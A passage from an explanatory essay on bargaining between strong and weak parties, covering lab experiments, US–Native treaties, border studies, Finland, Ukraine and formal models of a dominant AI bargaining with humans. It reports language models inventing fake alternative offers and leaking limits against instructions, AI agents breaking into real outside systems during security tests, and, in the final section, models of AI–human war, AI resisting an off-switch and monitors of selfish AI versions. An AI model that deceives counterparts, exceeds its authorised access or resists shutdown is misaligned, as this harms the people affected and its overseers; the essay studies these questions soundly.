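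When nearly equal players received a proposal of 78 to 22, the weaker one rejected it 62 per cent of the time. The two players' rejection rates imply that about 57 per cent of these pairs fought, as did about 45 per cent of the very unequal pairs who were offered 56 to 44. So a mismatch between the proposed split and the players' relative strength seems to make fighting more common, as Powell predicted, though for the very unequal pairs the increase over 36 per cent is statistically clear only in the later rounds. Fairness also had an effect, because the weaker of two nearly equal players often rejected 22 per cent even though accepting it offered slightly more than fighting.

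In a 2015 experiment that Herbst and colleagues cite, Ke and colleagues found a similar result with equally strong players. The share of pairs that fought rose from 24 to 55 per cent when the proposed division was 70 to 30 instead of equal. The players had earlier won a contest together as allies, which may have made an unequal division harder to accept.

Nearly equal players fought 37 per cent of the time when offered an equal split, slightly more than with the 56–44 proposal, because 35 per cent of those with the small advantage rejected the equal split. In the demand game they fought 27 per cent of the time, and almost half of all pairs split the points equally. Herbst and colleagues explain this by assuming that some people think an equal split is right and others think the division should follow strength. A fixed proposal then fails whenever the player it disadvantages thinks the other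 division is right. In the demand game, players clash only if the strong one insists on more than half and the weak one insists on half. If the rejection rates of 35 and 30 per cent match the shares of these types, that would happen in only about a tenth of pairs, so the explanation is plausible but leaves many fights unexplained.

#### When players name their own demands

Very unequal players who named their own demands fought 53 per cent of the time. The equal split is a natural meeting point for nearly equal players, and two-thirds of them demanded half. Very unequal players had no other obvious division to aim for, and only 13 per cent of them demanded half.

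Leventoğlu and Tarar suggested that a division in proportion to military strength would be a focal point. Nash's rule gives exactly that division in this game, but showing it to very unequal players only reduced fights from 53 to 51 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. So knowing which division follows from the balance of power doesn't seem to be enough. A proposal that the players could only accept or reject worked better.

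The very unequal pairs who agreed gave the strong player about 57 per cent of the prize and the weak player 32, and left the rest unclaimed. Strong players who fought got 58 per cent on average after paying for their effort, so those who agreed got roughly what they could have had from a fight. Weak players who fought got less than 1 per cent. The agreed division is closer to Powell's model, in which the strong side gets exactly its war payoff and the weak side keeps everything saved by not fighting, than to Nash's 78 and 22. The comparison somewhat favours Powell's model, because a deal was possible only if both players made modest demands. Pairs in which the strong player asked for 78 per cent were therefore more likely to fight.

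Weak players who reached a deal did better than most models with force predict, but more than half of the pairs didn't reach one. If we count the fights, weak players got about 15 per cent of the prize on average, compared with the 22 per cent that Nash's rule gives.

#### What the players did not have

In this experiment neither player owned any of the 549 points at the start, and a failure to agree led directly to a fight, so it tests the models in which refusal means war. An experiment comparing the two fallbacks directly would have to give each player a holding that keeps yielding a return while they disagree, and let either one attack at any time. It could then show whether a strong player who holds 60 per cent, and could expect 93 from fighting, leaves the division unchanged. The experiments with old claims suggest that some people would, at least for small sums. Hoffman and Spitzer's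 favoured players gave up far more than that, but they could not attack, and they were face to face with the person they would have been taking the money from.

Experiments with prizes of about 11 euros are also a poor guide to how people act when they could lose their land or their lives. A student who rejects 22 per cent of the prize out of pride loses about 2 euros. Fearon's cases of Finland and the Chechens suggest that people might act on the same pride in a real war, but laboratory experiments can't show how often.

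### Language models as bargainers

Researchers have also had language models bargain against each other. An experimenter can change a model's bargaining position by editing its instructions. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested four small OpenAI models on the sale of a house. The buyer could pay at most 235,000 dollars and the seller would accept at least 225,000, so a price of 230,000 would split the gain evenly. Each model negotiated with a copy of itself 100 times, and Shah and colleagues compared the results with earlier data on people who had bargained over the same house.

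People settled at a median price of 230,000 dollars, while the models settled between 225,000 and 228,500. As buyers, all four models started at or near the seller's minimum price. As sellers, three of them often revealed that minimum early, against their instructions.

Shah and colleagues then rewrote the instructions to make one or both sides strong or weak. A strong seller had a house in high demand and was in no hurry, while a weak seller wanted to sell in a recession "come what may". A strong buyer had several similar houses to choose from, and a weak buyer had young children, a cramped flat and no other leads. The table shows median prices, in thousands of dollars, when the models also had details of the house and of recent nearby sales.

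| Model | Balanced | Strong seller | Weak seller | Strong buyer | Weak buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 225.0 | 232.5 | 232.5 | 230.0 | 233.8 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 228.5 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |
| o4-mini | 226.3 | 226.3 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 233.8 |

If leverage mattered, prices would be higher with a strong seller than with a weak one, and lower with a strong buyer than with a weak one. GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini each settled on the same price whoever had the advantage. With o4-mini, a weak seller, who was in a hurry, got 8,700 dollars more than a strong seller, who could wait. Only GPT-4.1-mini showed the expected effect, and only for buyers, who paid 3,800 dollars less when they were strong. Without the details about the house, GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini settled at 225,000 dollars in every case, and with GPT-4.1-nano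 a strong buyer paid 4,000 dollars less than a weak one.

It is less clear how much prices should have changed. The new instructions described better or worse alternatives but left the two limits at 225,000 and 235,000. If we take those limits as the fallbacks, Nash's rule still gives 230,000 in every scenario. In Muthoo's house sale, a rival offer changes the price only if it is better than the deal already available, and these instructions gave no prices for the alternatives. Each side's instructions described only its own situation, so a buyer could not exploit a seller's desperation unless the seller revealed it. Impatience, which reduces a side's share of the gain in models with alternating offers, is the clearest reason for prices to change.

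So a constant price is not necessarily a mistake, though it is harder to defend at one end of the range. A higher price for a seller who has to sell is also harder to defend. In the experiment, these models did not consistently turn descriptions of strength into better deals. How people would have responded to the same descriptions is unknown, because the human data came only from the balanced version.

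The models sometimes lied about their fallback to make it seem better. Shah and colleagues found that o4-mini invented an alternative offer 7 per cent of the time and GPT-4.1-nano 5 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for people. The models did this more often when they had no details about the house to argue from.

The way a model talks can also change the result. Shah and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bianchi and colleagues in which certain negotiating behaviours raised a model's payoff by up to 20 per cent. They also cite a large competition in which agents that came across as warm reached agreements more often. These findings suggest that tone could matter at least as much in these tests as who had the better alternative, which would be hard to explain in a theory where only payoffs count.

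Shah and colleagues conclude that better models do not negotiate better, but their evidence comes from four small models from 2024 and 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. The results are a weak guide to a dominant AI in any case. A model that ignores its leverage in a conversation about a house might use it if its developers trained it to win negotiations, or if it planned ahead towards a goal of its own. Its expected outcome from a conflict would then matter, and a house sale does not test this because neither side can take the house by force.

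In 2026, AI agents from several companies broke into real outside computer systems during security tests. Anthropic (September 2026), in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, judged that its models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. The agents made no offer to the people whose systems they entered, so the incidents are evidence about whether AI agents respect a boundary in their way, but not about which fallback they would bargain from.

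## Treaties and borders between unequal powers

None of the experiments so far tests the most important case, in which a weak side already holds something and a strong side may attack at any time. Many neighbours have lived in that position for generations. Their history is harder to interpret than an experiment because nobody recorded each side's odds of winning. We have to work out from the terms of their deals what each side thought would happen without a deal.

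### Treaties between the United States and Native American nations

The United States signed almost 600 treaties and similar agreements with Native American nations between the Revolutionary War and about 1900. Most of the important ones moved a boundary, almost always at the expense of Native land. Plains Humanities describes the early treaties as a practical alternative to wars that the colonial powers could not win. After 1812 the settler population outgrew the Native one, and treaties became a way to buy land from people who rarely had any choice but to sell.

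Anderson and McChesney (1994), in *Raid or Trade?*, argued that whether settlers and Native nations negotiated or fought over land in a given period depended on the relative costs of the two. As The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* explains the model, a dispute is more likely to turn violent when fighting becomes less costly, perhaps because one side gets better weapons.

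Their main evidence is a count of treaties and battles. According to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, which summarizes their figures, treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840, but battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades. The change followed the creation of a standing army during the Mexican War of the 1840s. Before that, settlers and their militias did most of the fighting for Native land, so they bore much of the risk and expense. A standing army shifted these to soldiers and taxpayers elsewhere.

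In the example with 100 units, this amounts to a fall in the strong side's cost of conflict. Both families of models then predict worse terms for the weak side, but no extra battles if both sides know all the numbers. The extra battles make more sense if the government was guessing how much each nation would put up with, since in Fearon's model a strong side with lower costs makes riskier demands. The battles may also have had nothing to do with the army's cost, because in the 1840s the United States acquired Texas, Oregon and the Mexican lands in the west, and so came into conflict with many nations it had barely dealt with before.

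*Settler Colonialism Coercion and Activism* (2020) raises a different problem, that relations were coercive even where the two sides avoided open war. Anderson and McChesney count a land sale agreed under threat as a treaty, so their count is a poor measure of how freely Native nations traded. It is still useful for our question, because the threat-point models predict peaceful sales at prices that reflect the threat of war.

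#### Did the terms follow power?

Spirling (2012), in *U.S. Treaty Making with American Indians*, digitised all the documents and placed them on a scale according to how similar their wording was. The scale ran roughly from mild terms to harsh ones. In 1871 Congress took away the president's power to make treaties with the tribes, which let Spirling test whether the procedure affected the terms. The change had little effect. Terms became harsher over the nineteenth century as the United States gained economic and military power.

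Spirling (2014), in *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*, dates the worsening of treaty terms for American Indians to the 1820s, two decades before battles began to outnumber treaties. If both dates are right, the terms got worse while most dealings were still peaceful. This is hard to explain if both sides expected to keep living within the old boundaries whenever talks failed. The threat of removal seems to have worsened the terms well before the army carried it out on a large scale.

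In *The elasticity of force*, a thesis on the prices in these treaties, Wood (1992) also concluded that the government used its superior strength to pay less. According to the Independent Institute, it still paid a total of about 800 million dollars for Native land by the twentieth century, which would be roughly 40 cents an acre if spread over the whole contiguous United States. We would expect a buyer who could win a war but preferred to avoid paying for one to offer some positive price.

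#### How much was left

*Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples* (Farrell, Burow and McConnell, 2021) compares the historical and present-day lands of 380 tribes, using records from the 1500s onwards. According to Labroots' *Historical land dispossession makes Native Americans more vulnerable to climate change* (2021), the study found that Native nations have lost 98.9 per cent of their land, that more than 42 per cent of the tribes have no federally recognised land, and that the rest hold on average about 2.6 per cent of their former area. The tribes that survived also had to move an average of 150 miles, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Beyond 'Trail of Tears'*.

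In the example with 100 units, the weak side gets between 0 and 7 units in the models with low losses from war. Native nations started with everything and ended with about 1 unit in 100, so their starting share gave them very little protection. Bargaining does not account for the whole loss, though, because epidemics killed a large part of the Native population and governments took a lot of land without any agreement.

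Tribes also lost much of their land after the wars had ended. In 1887 they still held about 138 million acres. Congress then divided many reservations into individual plots and opened the remaining land to buyers, and by 1934 only about 48 million acres remained. This resembles Fearon's salami tactics, except that Congress usually didn't need the tribes' consent.

The government could not always keep its promises even when it wanted to. *Governing the United States and Tribal Rights* says that George Washington, who feared a war, ordered General Josiah Harmar to remove settlers from land that treaties had guaranteed to the tribes. Harmar evicted them, but more kept coming. The models treat the strong side as a single actor that chooses whether to respect a boundary, but here thousands of settlers could each gain by crossing it, and the government was unwilling to do what was needed to stop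 them. By 1786 several nations had responded by forming an alliance, the United Indian Nations.

A new discovery can undo an agreed boundary, as it did in the Black Hills. An 1868 treaty reserved the hills for the Lakota. Prospectors found gold there in 1874, which raised the value of the land without making the Lakota any stronger, and in 1877 the United States took the land under an agreement that most Lakota men had not signed. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than 100 million dollars in compensation. The Lakota have refused the money because they want the land, and a model that measures everything in units cannot capture that loss.

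### New borders on old lines

Evidence from other borders supports the status quo much more strongly. In *The Making of the Territorial Order*, Carter and Goemans (2011) collected data on the new international borders created by secession, partition and the use of force in the twentieth century. They checked whether these borders separated national groups, followed easily defended terrain, or followed earlier administrative lines such as the edges of provinces and colonies. They found that the administrative lines explained the borders best and that new international borders rarely followed new lines.

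Their explanation is close to a focal point. Negotiators need to agree on a line quickly, and afterwards people nearby need to know where it runs. An old provincial line is already on the maps, and local officials, courts and landowners have organised their affairs around it. No other line has these advantages, even if a different one would suit one side better.

Borders that followed old frontiers also produced fewer disputes later, and the disputes that did arise were much less likely to become military confrontations. *The temporal dynamics of new international borders* (Carter and Goemans 2014), by the same researchers, found that such borders also became stable faster.

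The use of old internal lines as international borders is probably the best historical evidence that a line can matter apart from the balance of power behind it. But the evidence comes largely from places where a new state was separating from an old one and both had used the same internal line. It is less informative about a strong state that wants land across an existing border. Negotiators may also have used old lines mainly where neither side badly wanted the land.

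Many of the old borders also resulted from earlier uses of power. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the borders between its republics, including Ukraine's recognised border, became international borders, although Soviet governments had drawn them for their own purposes.

#### Legal claims

International law can also help states settle on a border. In *Bringing Law to the Table*, Huth, Croco and Appel (2013) studied every negotiated settlement of a territorial dispute from 1945 to 2000. They expected law to work as a focal point when the relevant principles were clear and one state had the stronger claim under them. As predicted, states with a strong legal advantage were more likely to get favourable terms, and states without a strong claim were more likely to get unfavourable ones. Huth, Croco and Appel (2011) had earlier made the same argument about when states choose negotiation over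 force.

If the fallback is a fight, legal claims don't affect the outcome under Nash's rule unless a better claim brings allies or makes ignoring it more damaging. So these results count against a pure threat-point model. But the 2013 study includes only disputes that ended in a negotiated settlement. A strong state that cared little for the law could seize the land or leave the dispute open for decades, and that dispute would not appear in the data.

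### Conquest since 1945

Borders have moved by force much less dramatically since the Second World War than before it. Fazal (2022), in *The Return of Conquest?*, attributes this to a norm against taking territory. She points out that the United States invaded Afghanistan and Iraq and overthrew both governments, but left the borders as they were. This is evidence for the norm, but it also shows that a border can stay in place while the people inside it lose control of what happens there.

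Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, compiled more complete data and found that attempts to conquer whole states did become rare, but attempts to take parts of states remained far more common than earlier studies had reported. Before 1945, a state that wanted land often started a war and then tried to occupy a large area. Since then, states have more often used what Altman calls a fait accompli, seizing a small area, usually one with few people and no garrison, and trying to avoid a war.

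If a norm protected borders as such, small seizures should have declined too, but they did not. Altman infers that states avoid actions likely to start a war but worry much less about moving a border. His 2026 book, *Taking Territory*, extends the data to 175 attempts to take territory between 1918 and 2024. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), the book finds that the motives were often image, domestic politics or the ambitions of military officers, which would be left out of a calculation of units won and lost.

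In an earlier article, *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (2017), Altman found 112 cases from 1918 to 2016 in which a state seized territory, and only 13 in which a public threat led another state to hand it over. This fits poorly with models in which the weak side foresees what a war would bring and concedes in advance. The strong side's power still moves borders, but mostly because it takes a piece too small to fight over and leaves the other side to decide whether to start a war. The count would miss quiet concessions made before any public threat.

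*Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves* (Goettlich, 2025) looks at cases of non-conquest under nineteenth-century imperialism, well before the post-war norm of territorial integrity. The title suggests that powerful states may leave a weak country's borders alone out of consideration for each other. The weak country is then safe only while that arrangement lasts.

### Measuring the gap between power and holdings

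Powell's model predicts that war becomes more likely as the gap between power and holdings grows. The laboratory results of Herbst and colleagues tended to support this, but the holdings of real states are hard to measure. In *War, Power, and Bargaining* (2008), Reed, Clark, Nordstrom and Hwang used states' votes in the United Nations General Assembly to estimate how the benefits of the existing order were distributed, and combined these estimates with standard measures of military power. Their results broadly supported Powell's model, in that the effect of power on conflict depended on how benefits were already distributed.

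This evidence is modest. A vote in the General Assembly shows whether a government likes a policy, which may have little to do with whether it wants its neighbour's territory. The measures of power mostly count soldiers, steel and people, and reveal little about the losses a particular war would bring. A better test would compare the share of each disputed piece of land that each side holds with the share it could expect to win in a war. Nobody can observe that expected share, and governments have reason to misreport it.

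### Finland in 1939

In October 1939 the Soviet Union, with more than 40 times Finland's population, asked for a change in the border near Leningrad. It wanted several islands, a strip of the Karelian Isthmus, part of a peninsula in the far north, and a 30-year lease on a naval base at Hanko, close to the Finnish capital. In return it offered about twice as much land farther north, most of it forest.

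The Finnish leaders disagreed about what would happen if they refused. Foreign minister Eljas Erkko thought the Soviets were bluffing, so a refusal would leave the border unchanged. Marshal Mannerheim, who would have to lead the army, thought it was not ready for war and advised concessions. They were in effect arguing about whether the fallback was a status quo point or a threat point. The government offered some islands and a smaller change on the isthmus, but it refused the base. The Soviet Union attacked on 30 November.

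| | Soviet proposal, October 1939 | Peace treaty, March 1940 | Armistice, September 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land Finland gives up | About 2,800 km² | About 35,000 km² | The same land, and Petsamo in the north |
| Land Finland receives | About 5,500 km² | None | None |
| Naval base | Hanko | Hanko | Porkkala, near Helsinki |

The Winter War lasted three and a half months. Finland lost about a tenth of its territory, including the city of Viipuri, and more than 400,000 people left their homes in the ceded areas. About 26,000 Finns died. Finland joined Germany's attack on the Soviet Union in 1941 and recovered the land, but lost it again in 1944. The Soviet Union gave Porkkala back in 1956.

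Erkko was wrong about the fallback, and Finland gave up more than ten times as much land as Stalin had asked for. A threat-point model would seem to have led to a better choice, but it is less clear that accepting Stalin's terms would have been safe. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania accepted Soviet bases in the autumn of 1939, and the Soviet Union annexed all three in August 1940. On the second day of its war with Finland, the Soviet Union also set up a rival Finnish government under the exiled communist Otto Kuusinen, which suggests that it hoped for much more than a strip of land.

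Finland stayed independent partly because about 127,000 Soviet soldiers died or went missing in the war, and because Britain and France were considering sending troops. In Fearon's lottery the winner takes everything, but here the Soviet Union was winning and stopped early. The fighting seems to have raised Soviet estimates of the losses needed to take the rest of Finland. Finland therefore kept about nine-tenths of its land, far more than its odds of winning would suggest, though it lost lives and a province in the war. The comparison with the Baltic states covers only four countries, all with different geography, so it cannot show how often resistance helps.

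The 1940 border also ran close to an older one, the line that Peter the Great imposed on Sweden in 1721. Carter and Goemans found that negotiators prefer old lines, and here the stronger side chose which old line to use.

### The talks over Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine in 2014 and again, on a much larger scale, in 2022. By 2025 it held about a fifth of the country, and the two sides were bargaining over several lines.

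In the war between Russia and Ukraine, the status quo could mean the internationally recognised border, which Ukraine inherited from the Soviet republic, or the line of contact, where the armies stand. Russia has demanded more than either line would give it. In talks in Istanbul in June 2025, it called on Ukraine to withdraw from all four regions that Russia claimed to have annexed in 2022, including cities Russia had never captured. In October 2025, European leaders backed the line of contact as the starting point for negotiations. An American plan that became public the next month would have frozen the line in the south but required Ukraine to give up the part of the Donetsk region it still held.

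In October, Meduza's *The U.S. proposes a demilitarized zone in Donbas* (2026) described a new American plan, first reported by *The Economist*, for a demilitarised zone in Donbas, the Donetsk and Luhansk regions of eastern Ukraine. Under the plan, Ukraine would give up its bid to join NATO in exchange for investment and European Union membership, and Russia would get relief from sanctions. Kyiv refused to surrender territory, and Putin insisted that the land had always been Russia's.

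Russian, Ukrainian and American negotiators met in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November. Lippold (2026), in *Peace Talks or a New Map of Europe?*, calls these the first direct talks in nine months. Zoria (2026), in *Day one in Abu Dhabi*, reported that Russia still demanded the rest of the Donetsk region. The negotiators made some progress on prisoner exchanges and local truces.

At the end of November 2026, President Zelensky repeated that Ukraine was ready to stop the fighting where the armies stood, without recognising Russia's annexations. Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine Is Ready for a Front-Line Ceasefire. What Stands in the Way?* (2026) lists Russia's territorial demands and its opposition to European security forces as the main obstacles. On 4 December, European, Ukrainian and American officials met to prepare for more talks with Russia, and the European Commission said they were "fully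 aligned" (Fenbert, *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions*, 2026). As of 5 December, Russia and Ukraine had not agreed on a line.

Russia and Ukraine bargain while they fight, so the fallback when either refuses a proposal is another few months of war. Neither family of models fits this well. Refusal doesn't preserve what each side holds, because the line of contact keeps moving, and it doesn't lead to a single decisive battle either. Russia's demand for land it has not captured makes sense if it expects to capture that land eventually, or expects Washington to push Ukraine into giving it up.

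*Ukraine's president is ready to freeze the war where it stands* (Zoria, 2026) reports Zelensky's public warning that Russia would lose a million troops taking the 6,000 square kilometres it wants, or about 170 for each square kilometre. If Russia's leaders believed this and cared about the losses, the line of contact would meet the survival condition in Powell's model. But a weak side would want its opponent to believe the warning whether or not it was true. Russia's refusal to freeze the line suggests that its leaders either expect to lose fewer troops or are willing to accept losses on that scale.

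The recognised border still matters to Ukraine even though its army cannot restore it. A ceasefire leaves Ukraine's claim to the occupied land open, while a signed cession would be very hard to reverse, because other states would then treat the new line as the legal one. In the experiment by Gächter and Riedl, claims that could no longer be met still influenced what people agreed on. Ukraine's claim likewise affects what it will sign, but so far has not led to the land's return.

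### Borders that nobody tried to move

Most borders between strong and weak states are quiet in any given year, but this does not show that strong states usually respect them. Suppose that there are 100 such borders, and that at 80 of them the strong side would lose more from a war than it would gain from the land. Those 80 would survive even if no state respected borders. If the strong side moves 18 of the other 20, then 82 per cent of the borders survive. But the border itself, or the norm behind it, can have stopped the strong side in at most two of the 20 cases where it stood to gain.

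The same problem affects the studies above. Old administrative lines may look stable partly because nobody had a good reason to move them, and legal claims may do well in negotiated settlements partly because the most ruthless states didn't negotiate. The Native American record has the opposite bias, because on that continent the strong side wanted nearly all the land and could eventually take it with little difficulty. For a dominant party and a much weaker one, the relevant comparison is with the 20 borders or the treaties, not the average border.

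Some borders survive because third parties enforce them. Iraq conquered Kuwait in two days in August 1990, and Kuwait could not have recovered any territory alone. A coalition led by the United States drove Iraq out the following February and restored the old border. In terms of the models, Iraq judged its odds against Kuwait correctly but misjudged its odds against the states that might come to Kuwait's aid. In such cases, a weak state's share depends on whether outsiders have their own reasons to defend its border.

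Abramson and Carter, in *Systemic Instability and the Emergence of Border Disputes*, found that most territorial claims in Europe date from times when the region's great powers were in crisis, such as 1848 and 1870. This timing makes more sense if many states would like to move a border and wait until outside powers are too busy to stop them. Claims would have no reason to cluster in those years if borders survived only because neighbours thought them legitimate.

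Britain supported several Native American nations with arms and trade, and during the peace talks that ended the War of 1812 it proposed a separate territory for them between the United States and Canada. It dropped the demand to get a treaty. After that, no outside power had much interest in defending those nations' land.

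## Formal models of one dominant AI bargaining with humans

The treaty record suggests that a weak side does badly once the stronger side can fight it with little loss. Several writers have modelled what humans could expect from an AI that might lose almost nothing by fighting them. Most treat the AI side as one bargainer, whether it is a single system or many that act together.

### War between near equals

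Goldstein starts from Fearon's costly lottery and adds what each side already holds. Let $q$ be the AI's current share of all resources, $p$ its chance of winning a war, and $d$ the fraction of resources that the war would destroy. The winner takes whatever is left, so the AI prefers war to the status quo if

$$p(1-d) > q.$$

If a war destroyed a fifth of everything and the AI had an even chance of winning, the bargaining range for the AI's share would run from 40 to 60 per cent.

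AI systems legally own nothing today, so $q$ starts near zero. An AI with goals of its own would then be dissatisfied even if it would probably lose. With a one-in-ten chance of winning and the same destruction, it would expect 8 per cent from fighting, and humans could keep the peace by conceding about that much. Goldstein doubts that the two sides would find such a deal.

The AI and humans might fail to reach a deal because they disagree about the odds of winning a conflict. Suppose conflict would destroy a share $d$ of the 100 units at stake, with $d = 0.2$. The AI rates its chance of winning at 60 per cent, and humans rate it at 20 per cent. The AI then wants at least 48 units and humans want at least 64, which adds up to more than 100. In this model, no deal satisfies both sides if their estimates differ by more than $d/(1-d)$, here 25 percentage points. Powell found the same threshold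 for a sudden shift in power.

Goldstein gives many reasons to expect humans and AIs to disagree widely about their chances of winning a war. Scores on tests of AI ability don't convert into odds of victory. Nobody has fought such a war, which might be mostly over data and networks, and biological weapons would do nothing to machines. AIs may also interpret evidence differently from humans, and many people may assume that AI can never be more than an obedient tool. If humans are certain they would win, no deal exists with an AI that rates its own chances above 25 per cent.

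Goldstein also expects AI capabilities to keep growing, sometimes in jumps, which could give humans a reason for a preventive war. Some concessions would also shift power. Accepting an off-switch would weaken the AI in the next dispute, and winning the right to improve itself would strengthen it. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even a limited right shifts power a little. But by Powell's threshold, a shift of a few points in the odds gives neither side a reason to fight, so a limited right could still work.

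A war might also escalate because the two sides have no natural place to stop. Human armies sometimes spare civilians or stop at a river, partly because the enemy can do the same in return. AIs may have no civilians, cities or land that humans could spare. In Goldstein's illustration, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. A side that holds back alone gets nothing, and its opponent gets 0.3. With these numbers, a side should hold back only if it thinks the other will probably do so too.

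Goldstein suggests giving AIs their own territory, such as Antarctica, so that both sides would have a border to recognise. Carter and Goemans found that new borders did best where they followed lines people already used, which is a reason for caution, although a coastline is at least easy to see.

All this applies to AI with roughly human-level power. Goldstein leaves out dramatically stronger systems, comparing them to people who step on anthills, because the losses from conflict shrink as the gap in power grows. Humans could keep at most $1 - p(1-d)$ without giving the AI a reason to fight. In the example with 100 units, where a war destroys 12, this is 16.4 units. (It was 7 in the earlier models because the strong side bore only 2 units of the loss.) If the AI had a 99.9 per cent chance of winning and a war destroyed only 1 per cent, the two sides could still make a deal, but humans would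 keep at most 1.1 units.

### What humans had before AI

Mohseni studies the very unequal case. The model has one unit of resources, which stands for everything humans had before AI. If humans keep a share $x$, their payoff is

$$u_H(x) = 1 - e^{-sx},$$

where $s$ is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans had everything and $s$ was 1, so their payoff was $b_H = 1 - 1/e$, or about 0.63. This is the no-interaction baseline.

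If AI makes resources $s$ times as productive, humans need only a share $x_h = 1/s$ of them to live exactly as well as before. If $s$ is 10, $x_h$ is 0.1.

Humans' disagreement point is lower than the baseline if they would lose something when bargaining fails, either in a fight or by being outbid for land and energy. If they would lose half of their old payoff, their disagreement point is about 0.32, and they would do better to accept any deal worth more than that.

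This baseline measures how well off humans are, not how much they own. A deal that gave humans a tenth of the resources would leave them as well off as before, even though they would lose the other nine-tenths.

### How much leverage humans would need

Suppose the AI doesn't care about humans at all. It produces $\kappa$ units of whatever it values from each unit of resources, as long as humans get enough to maintain the labour, institutions and infrastructure it uses. Without these, it produces only a fraction $\theta$ of that amount. The fraction $\theta$ is the AI's independence, which is 1 if humans add nothing.

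Let $\gamma$ be the cost that humans can impose if bargaining fails, as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources. The AI then gets $\kappa(\theta - \gamma)$ without a deal, and $\kappa(1 - x)$ from a deal that leaves humans a share $x$ and keeps their support. It prefers the deal if

$$x < 1 - \theta + \gamma.$$

An AI that does not care about humans will therefore leave them as well off as before only if $x_h$ is below $1 - \theta + \gamma$. If $x_h$ is 0.1 and humans cannot impose costs, they are safe only if the AI would lose more than a tenth of its output without them. If it would lose 5 per cent, they must also be able to destroy more than another 5 per cent. If it would lose nothing, $\gamma$ must exceed $x_h$, so humans must be able to destroy more than a tenth of what the AI could produce.

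Capability $\kappa$ cancels out, because a more capable AI gains more from human help but can also produce more alone. Capability matters only through Mohseni's assumptions that more capable AIs need humans less and that any given damage is a smaller fraction of what they produce. Both are plausible, but they are not results of the model.

Comparative advantage means that even an AI that is better at everything gains by leaving some work to humans, and some people hope this will keep humans useful. But it shows only that $\theta$ is below 1, and humans need the AI's gain from their work to exceed the share they live on.

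*AGI & War* argues that the United States would gain little by conquering Mexico, a weaker trading partner, because most of the value in the present economy comes from people, who are hard to control. If AI made human labour cheap, people would live mainly on income from property, which is much easier to seize. So today's peace between unequal countries is poor evidence about a world with independent AI.

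Humans may not get a good deal even when they have enough leverage to make one possible. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, it gives them either their fallback or the minimum that keeps them useful, whichever is larger. Suppose that minimum is 5 per cent of resources, $s$ is 10 and the fallback payoff is 0.32. Humans then get a payoff of about 0.39, compared with 0.63 before AI, even if the AI depends on them completely.

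Mohseni also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameters. Humans had enough leverage in 62 per cent of the combinations, but an AI that didn't care about humans left them better off in only 37 per cent. These figures depend on the parameter ranges Mohseni chose, so they are not probabilities.

The model's two fallbacks can be inconsistent. If the AI is fully independent and $\gamma$ is zero, it has all the resources after bargaining fails, so humans should have none, but the model can still give them a positive fallback. Counting whatever humans could keep as a loss to the AI would be more consistent.

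Suppose that humans could defend 15 per cent of the resources against a fully independent AI. Then $\gamma$ is 0.15, which is above $x_h$, so a deal that restores their old welfare exists. With their 15 per cent and no help from AI, their payoff would be only 0.14. Under Nash's rule with equal bargaining power, they get about 7 per cent of the resources along with the AI's technology, for a payoff of about 0.52. Being able to defend some resources therefore helps them a great deal, but they still give up about half of those resources and end up worse off than before AI.

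### How much the AI would have to care

Humans with no leverage can do well only if the AI cares about them. Mohseni measures how much it cares by a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The AI's payoff is $(1-\alpha)$ times its own output plus $\alpha$ times the human payoff. An AI with $\alpha = 1$ is perfectly aligned, meaning it wants only what is good for humans.

Leaving humans the share $x_h$ costs a fully independent AI $\kappa x_h$ of its own output and gives humans $b_H$. The AI gains by doing this only if $\alpha b_H > (1-\alpha)\kappa x_h$, so $\alpha$ has to be at least

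$$\frac{\kappa x_h}{\kappa x_h + b_H}.$$

This minimum applies whatever rule the two sides bargain by. The requirement is somewhat higher if the AI has all the bargaining power.

| AI capability $\kappa$ | Minimum $\alpha$ when $x_h = 0.1$ | Required $\alpha$ when $x_h = 0.1$ and the AI has all the bargaining power | Minimum $\alpha$ when $x_h = 1/\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
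| 100 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.996 | 0.61 |

The exact values depend on the units for the two payoffs, so an $\alpha$ of 0.61 means little by itself. It matters more whether the requirement rises towards 1. It does in the second and third columns, because the AI finds ever more valuable uses for each unit of resources while humans still need a tenth of them. Mohseni calls this the premise of insatiable goals. In the last column, humans' productivity with resources rises as fast as the AI's capability, and the requirement stays the same.

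Mohseni's results depend heavily on the premise that the value of resources to the AI grows with its capability. About 42 per cent of the parameter combinations required an $\alpha$ of at least 0.9 under this premise, and none did without it. There is a good argument that an AI with almost any open-ended goal would want more resources, but it is less obvious that each extra unit would become increasingly valuable to the AI relative to its value to humans.

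An AI might also care about a substitute for human welfare, such as a score that people give it. If its $\alpha$ is 0.9 but only half of the substitute follows real human welfare and the other half is fixed, it bargains like an AI with an $\alpha$ of about 0.82.

The AI's care for humans also has to last. If versions of an AI that keep more resources spread faster, a version that leaves humans a tenth of its resources will lose share to one that leaves them nothing. Mohseni finds that monitors can prevent this only if they take away more than a tenth of the selfish version's resources on average. If they catch half of the selfish AIs, they must take more than a fifth from each one they catch.

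### Before the AI is independent

For a time, humans might be able to stop AI development before losing their leverage. In a two-period version of the model, they stop it if the later bargain would leave them worse off than the present one. This is often wasteful, because a different division in the later period would have been better for both sides, but the AI cannot be trusted to offer it.

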